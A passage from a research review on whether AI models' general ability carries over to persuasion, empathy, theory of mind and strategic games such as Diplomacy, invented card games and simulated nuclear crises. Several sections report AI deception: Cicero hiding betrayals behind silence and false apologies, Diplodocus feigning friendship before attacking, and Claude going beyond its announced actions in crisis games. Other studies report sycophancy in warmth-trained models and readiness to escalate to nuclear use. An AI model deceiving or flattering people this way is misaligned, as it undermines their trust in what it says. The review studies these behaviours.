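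Transfer is much less certain, because none of these studies tested whether training a model on mathematics makes it better at persuading people. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, from language models trying to persuade each other. Models with low mathematics scores were easier to persuade, but a persuader's own mathematics score made little difference to its success. Switching on step-by-step reasoning lowered the average success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan. Adding the text of the reasoning to the argument did help, which may be another case of longer messages being more persuasive.

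If training in reasoning carried over strongly to persuasion, we would expect a more consistent benefit than that. But these studies compared finished models arguing with other machines, often over simple questions, so they can't rule transfer out. Testing for transfer with human listeners would not be hard. Yin and colleagues already have copies of one small model, some given further training only in mathematics and others only in chat, and the Llama results show that people respond to arguments from models not much larger. Several thousand paid listeners would probably be enough to find out whether the mathematics training made any difference to persuasion.

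## Empathy and understanding other minds

A model can win an argument without knowing much about the person it is arguing with. In the persuasion experiments, supplying facts helped much more than tailoring the message to the listener. Persuading a general to surrender would probably take more than facts. A good negotiator might notice that the general is ashamed rather than afraid, realize that he wrongly expects reinforcements, and find words that make surrender bearable.

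People use the word empathy for several different abilities: recognising what someone feels, inferring what they believe or want (theory of mind), responding in a way that comforts them, and sharing their feelings, as when a friend's grief makes you sad. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a confidence trickster may read a victim's feelings accurately without sharing them, and a loyal friend may share your feelings but not know how to comfort you.

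Researchers can test recognition and inference with questions that have an answer key, and they can ask people whether a reply was comforting. Neither method establishes whether a model feels anything. The broad-competence claim doesn't directly depend on whether it does, because the claim concerns what a system can do. But people's beliefs about whether a machine feels anything affect how much its words comfort them.

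### Tests of emotional intelligence

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In a harder one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The five options include cancelling the meeting to have a coffee with him and telling him the meeting is extremely important. The models averaged 81%, and people averaged 56%.

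The human figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, which mostly tested university students. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were those available in December 2024 and January 2025 and are far weaker than today's.

A high score may partly reflect textbook knowledge. The test designers took many of the correct answers from psychological theory, including a theory of when to accommodate a colleague and when to compromise. A model trained on the textbooks has an advantage over a student who hasn't read them. The questions for several of the tests are also online, so they may have been in the models' training data.

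Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave them to 467 people along with the originals. The new versions were about as difficult as the old ones, and people's scores on the two correlated at 0.46. These results are better evidence of skill than the 81%, because a model can't write a workable new question about emotions just by remembering an old one.

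All of these questions describe the situation in words. One of the test batteries has a separate part on recognising emotion from non-verbal cues, which Schlegel and colleagues did not use. A model that can explain how ashamed people behave might still miss the shame in someone's voice. Other programs read emotion from video and audio, and Schlegel and colleagues report that these now match human accuracy, but they come from a field that has worked on the problem since the 1990s. The language models, by contrast, seem to have learned about emotions from general text, without special training in psychology.

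### How empathic people find the replies

Knowing what would comfort someone is different from comforting them. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies comparing replies to patients from chatbots with those from doctors, nurses and other health workers. Raters found the chatbot more empathic in 13 of the studies, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The reviewers could pool data from 13 of the 15 studies, which gave a standardised difference of 0.87 in favour of AI, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

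A standardised difference, d, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves with the same spread, it also gives the probability P that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.87}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.73$$

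Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AI reply would win about 73% of the time, which is a large difference, but many human replies would still beat the AI's.

The evidence behind the figure is weak. Raters judged only written text, and all the pooled studies used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old. The raters were usually clinicians, students or patients standing in for the person who had asked the question. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure, often a single question with a scale from 1 to 5. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

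The human competition was also often poor. Four of the studies took their material from Reddit, where a doctor answering strangers for free has little reason to write a long, considerate reply. In another study, ChatGPT's full-length answers got higher ratings than those of plastic surgery staff, but the ratings of its brief answers did not differ significantly from the staff's. As with persuasion, some of the machine's advantage seems to come from writing more than a busy person would.

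Length doesn't fully explain why raters find models more empathic. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, hired writers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. These writers averaged 234 words, at least as many as any of the three models. Raters still found the models more empathic, with standardised differences of about 0.4. That is roughly half the difference in the medical studies, perhaps because these writers were trying harder.

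Almost all the medical studies hid from the raters who had written each reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how beliefs about the writer affect ratings. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and those replies also made them feel better. Some participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI, and that suspicion alone lowered their ratings.

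The effect of the label came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, and was weaker for replies that mostly showed understanding. This makes sense, since people can believe a machine has understood them without believing it is sad for them. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people prefer a human even in some cases where they rate the AI's words higher or have to wait for the human.

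So a letter that readers would otherwise find more comforting than a person's can comfort them less if they know a machine wrote it. Better writing would not necessarily solve this. Concealing the machine's identity could, but readers who are told the truth would still miss whatever comfort comes from believing that another person cares.

### A template for comfort

Gueorguieva and colleagues think they know why readers like the machine's words. They divided supportive replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings and giving advice. After labelling each phrase with its tactic, they could write a reply as a string of letters and look for patterns. Most of the models' replies contained this one:

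`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

X stands for an expression of the writer's own emotion, P for a paraphrase, V for a validation, E for an encouraging remark about the person, A for advice and I for information. A question mark means an item is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the bracketed tactics in any order. This invented reply fits the pattern: "I'm so sorry. You've looked after your father for months without help, and anyone would be exhausted. You're clearly a devoted daughter. A local carers' group might be able to give you a weekend off."

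The pattern matched 88% to 92% of the replies from the three models and 61% of those from the hired writers. A longer version matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and accounted for most of the text in them. It matched 60% to 83% in a separate sample not used to find it.

The 61% figure shows that people often follow the same sequence. The models also ranked the tactics in almost the same order of popularity as the hired writers did. They seem to have learned the most common human way of comforting someone and rarely depart from it. None of the three models ever mentioned a similar experience of its own, whereas 17% of the hired writers did, as did 68% of Reddit commenters in a second study. The models also seldom asked questions.

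This arguably isn't competence at all, because a reply that would suit almost anyone requires little understanding of the person who receives it. A rater who reads one reply won't notice that the next person got much the same one, but someone who comes back every night for a month will probably notice the repetition. The template would also work badly for a person who needs a question or blunt disagreement more than further validation.

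The obvious reply is that it hardly matters if the sentences come in a predictable order, as long as the person feels better and copes better afterwards. People use formulas too, for example in letters of condolence, and nobody concludes that they are incompetent. A model also has to understand a message to paraphrase it well.

This reply seems right, but most of the evidence doesn't meet the standard it sets, because a stranger's rating of a single message is not an outcome. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot appeared to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. This comes much closer to meeting the standard, but because the chatbot was designed for therapy, the trial provides less evidence about what a general model can do without special preparation. They also cite studies linking conversations with language models to less loneliness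 and better mental health, though some of these report only associations.

### Warmth and accuracy

A comforting reply can also be wrong. Some of the comforting manner of recent models comes from developers deliberately training them to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the University of Oxford tested how this training affects a model's other abilities.

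Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite its replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm versions. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London.

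Most of the models trained to be warm did as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, so their errors did not simply reflect a loss of general ability. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. This suggests that the warm style caused the errors, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and the models learned the two habits together.

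*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The team trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm versions. Training on the original replies lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. A Llama model's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% after training on the originals but rose to 41% after training on the warm versions. Its score on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is training on casual conversation and then testing on something else.

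Both groups could be right about the models they used. Shi and colleagues tested small models and trained them on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Ibrahim and colleagues left their smallest model out of the cold-style comparison, and it was the only one whose broad-knowledge score fell after warmth training, by 8.6 points. Small models may lose ability after almost any extra training of this kind, while the damage to larger models may depend more on the style.

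Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, using a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one where a user might want false agreement, and a warm one for emotional support. They tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The test has only 125 questions, but the versions with a matched tone were more honest than the always-warm versions in all six comparisons, which covered three models and two sets of training data. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 51% with a matched tone and 22% with constant warmth. A model can apparently be warm without becoming dishonest if its developer supplies examples of when to be warm.

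Newer models still have trouble with this balance. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. They were often sycophantic, agreeing with users when they shouldn't have, but they rarely failed to acknowledge a user's feelings. Instructing them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly more likely to dismiss users' feelings, and about half of these new failures were severe. Despite their strength in other domains, these models did not reliably combine accuracy with warmth, as a skilled doctor does when correcting a frightened patient.

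### Reasoning about what others believe

The standard test of theory of mind is a story about a boy named Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one, and the person being tested must say where Maxi will look for it. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), when psychologists first tried this in the early 1980s, no child aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, while 86% of those aged six to nine did. Harder versions add layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Maxi believes about his mother.

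This looks like a problem that careful reasoning should solve, so it is a good place to check whether the training that made models better at mathematics also helps them understand people. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to compare reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. HiToM has stories with up to four layers of belief and some deceptive characters, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with reasoning.

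| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

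The reasoning versions scored lower than their non-reasoning counterparts in every pairing on ToMATO and higher in every pairing on ToMBench, mostly by small margins. On HiToM they scored higher in two pairings and lower in three. The Qwen pairs best isolate the effect of reasoning because each is a single model with its reasoning switched off or on, while the paired OpenAI models differ in many other ways.

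More reasoning could even lower scores. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, its HiToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. They argue that long deliberation suits mathematics, where a model can check each step, but causes errors on social questions, where a model can reason its way from a correct first impression to a wrong answer.

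A limit on output length may explain part of this. Where the settings allowed, Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words, averaging about four characters in English). DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would fall, so the model may have run out of room before it could answer some of the questions. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That could mean that less reasoning improves social judgement, or just that the model now had room to answer.

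A moderate amount of reasoning did help. DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers directly, improved from 66.5% to 72.3% on HiToM when instructed to think step by step. Gong and colleagues therefore claim only that the gains from reasoning in mathematics and code do not fully transfer to understanding people.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, are more positive. An older model, GPT-3, could pass simple belief tests but failed after changes in wording that seem trivial to a person. De Haan and colleagues wrote new variations, so that the models could not have memorised them, and found that reasoning models coped with such changes more consistently. They attribute this to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. Much of the benefit of mathematics practice in the training experiments was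 of the same kind.

But reasoning training can also strengthen a bias in how models judge beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models 192 versions of a story in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Larger models did better when the first character hadn't seen the move, but worse when that character had seen it and so knew the new location. The wording of the question explains much of this. Models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones when the last sentence began "X thinks the book is in the" than when it said X went to get the book. People tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be untrue, and the models seem to have learned to associate the word with false beliefs. Further training for reasoning made the effect stronger.

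Gong and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) included some newer models in a study of what listeners infer beyond the literal words. If someone says "some of the tests failed", most people conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be literally true if they all had. In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, more reasoning made the literal reading of "some" or "or" more common. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "some but not all" in 52% of cases when the researchers cut its reasoning off after 128 tokens, and in 1% when they let it finish.

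Reading "some" more literally is a change of interpretation more than an error, because both readings are legitimate. Thinking improved inferences that depend on context. For example, a man asked whether he left fingerprints might reply that he wore gloves, which means no. On one set of indirect answers like this, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points with thinking switched on. DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally when it reasoned, so reasoning does not necessarily make models more literal.

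Kou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is close to a direct test of transfer. The base version of OLMo-3, an open model, understood 67.0% of indirect answers before this training and 67.7% after it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero went from 66.7% to 66.0%. The training made essentially no difference to how well these models understood what people meant. However, the models had to answer immediately, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit they might have gained from thinking first.

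## Strategic conflict: Diplomacy, card games and simulated nuclear crises

In a conflict, each side's best choice depends on what the other side will do. A human strategist has to plan ahead, guess what opponents want and believe, and persuade some of them. We tend to expect someone who is very good at one of these to be decent at the others. Cicero, which did well against people in Diplomacy, a game that needs both planning and negotiation, had a separate component for each. By 2026, general-purpose language models could play unfamiliar strategy games well without such components, but the evidence of their ability is much stronger for games with fixed rules and a clear winner than for anything like a real crisis.

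### Cicero's planner and its language model

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls a majority of them wins. Each turn, players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Promises made in negotiation are not binding. The seven powers start out fairly even, so a player needs allies to get ahead and usually has to betray them to win.

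*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, Meta's program for the game. On each turn, Cicero used the board and its conversations so far to estimate what the other players would do. A planning module chose moves for Cicero and moves to suggest to its allies. A language model then wrote messages to match the plan, and a filter removed any message that would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero repeated these steps as the conversation went on.

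Meta trained the language model separately, starting with a model of 2.7 billion parameters that had learned from internet text and training it further on more than 40,000 human games from a Diplomacy website. Meta also used software to label the messages in those games with the moves they referred to, so that the model could learn to write messages that supported a plan.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A player can win at Diplomacy through good tactics alone, so these results do not prove that Cicero had mastered negotiation, although some newspapers took them as proof.

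To separate the two, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues first had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Some groups wrote freely, some could only exchange information about moves, and others had their messages replaced with random ones from old games. The best of these arrangements gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, which is within the margin of error, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

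People may pay more attention to messages than copies of Cicero do, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games against human players. They counted a message as persuasive if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not planned before the negotiation. Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it persuaded and deceived people less than the human players did, and the human players could reliably tell it was a machine.

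Talk may have only a modest effect even between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that in human games, players who discussed specific moves, built rapport or complimented others tended to gain more supply centres. But the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24, and players who are doing well may simply have more to talk about.

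Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives a more flattering account of its diplomacy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes his explanation of a trick that nobody had designed. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so when it was about to betray someone, every draft gave the betrayal away and a filter rejected it. Cicero therefore sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in the training games often wrote this after a silence. Players tended to forgive it, at least the first time.

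Planning could even produce a kind of diplomacy without words. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. In one game it moved into Zijlstra's home territory, then made a series of tactically useless moves in support of Zijlstra's units, which looked like an offer of friendship. Once Zijlstra began to cooperate, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. But Diplodocus could not have learned to write English by getting better at choosing moves, for the same reason that AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go. Cicero needed a second model, with its own training data and filters, to negotiate in words.

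### Fifty card games nobody had played before

A current language model can play a strategy game without a separate planner, since it can read the rules and reply with a move. But its training text includes a great deal about poker and Diplomacy, so a good result in those games may partly reflect memory. To address this, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, wrote a program that invents card games. Each game has two players, betting and hidden cards, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Of 12,351 games the program produced, 2,000 passed checks on properties such as fairness between the two seats. The researchers then picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

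In one of these games, Alice and Bob play with the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Each starts with ten chips, puts three in the pot and gets three cards. Alice may look at one of Bob's cards if hers are all the same suit, and Bob may look at one of hers if he has at least two clubs or three hearts. In the first round they can bet any amount. If the game goes to a second round, each can first take another look, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it, and both draw a card. The player with more chips then gets a free look. At the end the higher hand wins, after adding three points for a pair of jacks and subtracting three for every king. The full rules include further complications, such as a possible card swap. A good first bet depends on what each player might learn later, and nobody could have memorised the right one.

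Twelve models played 40,412 matches. For every match there was a second one with the seats swapped and the same random seed, to reduce the effect of luck. Shadarevian and colleagues then estimated each model's strength, α, from the equation

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

where y is the number of chips model i gained minus the number model j gained, and ε is luck. The twelve strengths add up to zero, so a positive number means better than average for this group.

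| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
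| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

*Added in September 2026, with fewer opponents and so wider intervals.

Newer and larger models generally did better, as we would expect if intelligence implies broad competence. The order at the top is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra's interval overlaps with those of the next five models.

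### How general the skill is

A model could earn a high average by being excellent at a few games and mediocre at the rest. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore estimated each model's strength on each game separately. They then separated the variation due to some models being stronger overall from the variation due to models doing unusually well or badly on particular games. After a correction for chance, the game-specific variation was 0.34 times as large as the variation in overall strength, so overall strength accounted for about 75% of the total (1/1.34).

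Much of that is due to Llama 3.3, which was bad at almost everything. Without it, the ratio rises to 0.65 and the share due to overall strength falls to about 61%. The interval around 0.65 runs from 0.14 to 1.31, so the share among the remaining models could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

After removing each model's average strength, the analysis also found a single factor that accounts for 38% of the remaining variance, which reflects how a model's results differ from game to game. It is therefore not a general factor of the kind found in benchmark scores. In games that score high on this factor, strong models pull further ahead and weak ones fall further behind. These tend to be games where the best move depends heavily on what happens later in the deal.

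When the researchers sorted the games into thirds by this dependence on later events, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the lowest third, 3.0 in the middle and 5.0 in the highest. On the eight games rated hardest by a broader measure, the gap was 5.6 chips, or 1.7 times the gap across all fifty. Some of the increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them reduces the ratio to 1.35. A test of only simple games would understate how far the strongest models are ahead.

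The ranking also held up outside the original fifty games. It predicted results on ten newly generated betting games with a rank correlation of 0.96. Across ten models, the correlation was 0.95 for the combined results of six less similar games: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation.

Perhaps the ranking predicts new games only because better models are better at everything. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The standard formula is

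$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose models' ranks on the fifty games and their ranks on the six new ones each had a correlation of 0.7 with their ranks on LMArena. After controlling for LMArena rank, the correlation between the two game rankings would be (0.95 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.90, which is the figure the researchers found. With only ten models, the true value could be as low as 0.34.

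So models seem to have a skill at strategic games that carries over from one game to another and that a general ranking doesn't fully capture. This is good evidence of generality within strategy, but it also suggests that forecasters can't infer strategic ability from overall quality alone. LMArena is an imperfect control because it measures which answers people like. A ranking by mathematical ability might have explained more of the pattern.

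Stronger models were also more predictable. The researchers described each game by five properties, such as its size and the importance of private information, and used them to predict each model's strength at that game. They call the typical prediction error, after allowing for chance, local jaggedness. It was 0.35 for Llama 3.3, 0.17 for Qwen 3.5 and between 0.08 and 0.12 for the leading models from the spring. A low value means only that a model's results on one game are a good guide to its results on similar games, since the measure involves no comparison with people.

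### Playing well without knowing the opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium strategy for 27 of the 50 games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy from both seats can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Five leading models broke even against a player using this strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose an option that lost it nothing.

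This may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.1 did no better than the earlier Sonnet 4.6. If a model already plays an easy game almost perfectly, a more capable one has little room to improve. The hardest games are too large to solve in this way, so nobody knows how close the models come to playing them perfectly.

An equilibrium player also doesn't need to understand its opponent, so excellent results in these games are weak evidence of the theory of mind that a negotiator needs. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Another language model rated the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Planning further ahead was associated with larger winnings in games that reward planning, as was thinking about hidden cards in games where they matter most. Reasoning about the opponent had no similar association.

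The models could exploit an opponent when told how it played. In one experiment they faced fixed programs, and seeing a program's strategy improved their results by about 0.7 chips a game. On the five games where the researchers could calculate the best possible reply, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it or came very close when given a description of the strategy. Without the description, they scored 0.81 and 0.71 on a scale from the worst reply (0) to the best (1). They had little chance to work out the strategy, because each match was a single deal and they remembered nothing from earlier ones.

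Longer games with more players have gone less well for language models, at least the cheaper ones. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) uses a German card game in which four players collect sets of animals over 50 to 60 turns. Players bid in auctions and can also offer face-down cards for another player's animals, and those cards may all be worthless. A simple handwritten program that counted cards and estimated everyone's money ranked above six of the seven language models. The models received the same information, but some bid against themselves or started trades when they had no money. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly beat all three programs in the study.

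All seven were inexpensive models run at low reasoning effort, so the strongest systems might well avoid these mistakes. But the failures show that a model can know the rules and understand bluffing, yet still lose track of its money over a long game.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, and the side that had escalated further generally gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game.

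Some scenarios had a deadline and others could run for 40 turns. Leaving out the three games in which a model faced its own copy, the records were:

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could push it with little risk. Claude was more deceptive. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than announced once the crisis became serious.

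GPT-5.2's reputation became an advantage in games with deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then jumped to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat, and lost to a nuclear attack. These models could describe an opponent's possible deception and still not act on it.

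The reversal is based on very few games. If deadlines made no difference, splits at least as uneven as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still occur about 6% of the time. The two results are also not independent, because the two models played each other in six of the games. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

In the card games, random sets of just 12 games gave nearly the same ranking as all 50. In the simulated crises, by contrast, GPT-5.2 seems to have lost more because it was reluctant to escalate than because it misread the situation. Payne suspects that post-training on human preferences made it cautious, though outsiders can't check this. As with models that refuse to write manipulative text, a poor record may reflect unwillingness more than inability.

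Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and none of the three models ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The models were therefore bad at getting an enemy to yield, although they only played against other models that never made concessions.

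### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that it is a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure and a game without people can't do that. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what human leaders would do. It matters less for studying how the models behave, and Panda and Reddie accept that such games can help with that.

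They also offer an explanation for the escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts discuss how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on these texts and statements would have learned a rather aggressive version of strategy.

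League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reply that the game itself may be responsible. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after Red received extra nuclear weapons, but used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, so the goal may not fully explain the different results.

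The proposed test is simple and would need only a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario. The runs would differ only in whether the players are given a goal and whether they choose moves from a list. If escalation disappeared when the players set their own goals, the training texts would be a less convincing explanation for it.

A game's rules can encourage escalation. In *Age of LLM*, a small war game that Ricci (2026) built, 15 models played 54 matches, and 85% ended in a nuclear victory. The models sent each other many diplomatic messages, but only one match ended in peace. A side that launched alone won outright, and a win was worth three points while peace was worth only one. Ricci attributes much of the pattern to these rules.

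A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the game counts. Suppose a side will certainly lose unless it escalates. Escalation has a probability p of bringing victory and a probability q of causing a catastrophe. Let V be how much better victory is than defeat, and D how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. Escalating is worthwhile if

$$pV > qD$$

A player who cares only about winning sees defeat and destruction as equally bad, so D is zero and any chance of victory justifies escalation. If D is a hundred times V, a 1% risk of catastrophe cancels out even certain victory. GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline looks like the first case. But the models may not have been thinking only about winning, since Payne (2026) notes in *Shall we play a game?* that they had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be.

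### Winning a game and judging a conflict

Payne's games between identical models show how far skill at a game can differ from good judgement. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, although one side slowly lost territory. Claude was the best strategist of the three models by its record in games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 was the worst, but most people would rather live in the world simulated in GPT-5.2's game than in Claude's.

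Payne fixed the goal and the possible moves in advance, as the rules of chess do. Leaders in a real crisis have to work out much of this for themselves. They may disagree with their advisers about what is worth fighting for, or think of an option nobody had listed. They may also never learn whether a decision was right, because nobody can rerun the crisis with a different choice.

Developers can train models on well-defined games through self-play, as they did with AlphaZero, so we should expect skill at such games to improve quickly wherever developers want it to. Models can't practise real crises this way, and there has never been a nuclear war between states to learn from. Judgement in crises might still improve through transfer from games or from the histories and memoirs in pre-training text, but none of these studies tests for that.

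A comparison with people would help too, since human leaders also misread each other, but Payne's tournament had no human players. Payne cites an earlier experiment with a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Those were older models, though, and experts in a wargame don't face real consequences either.

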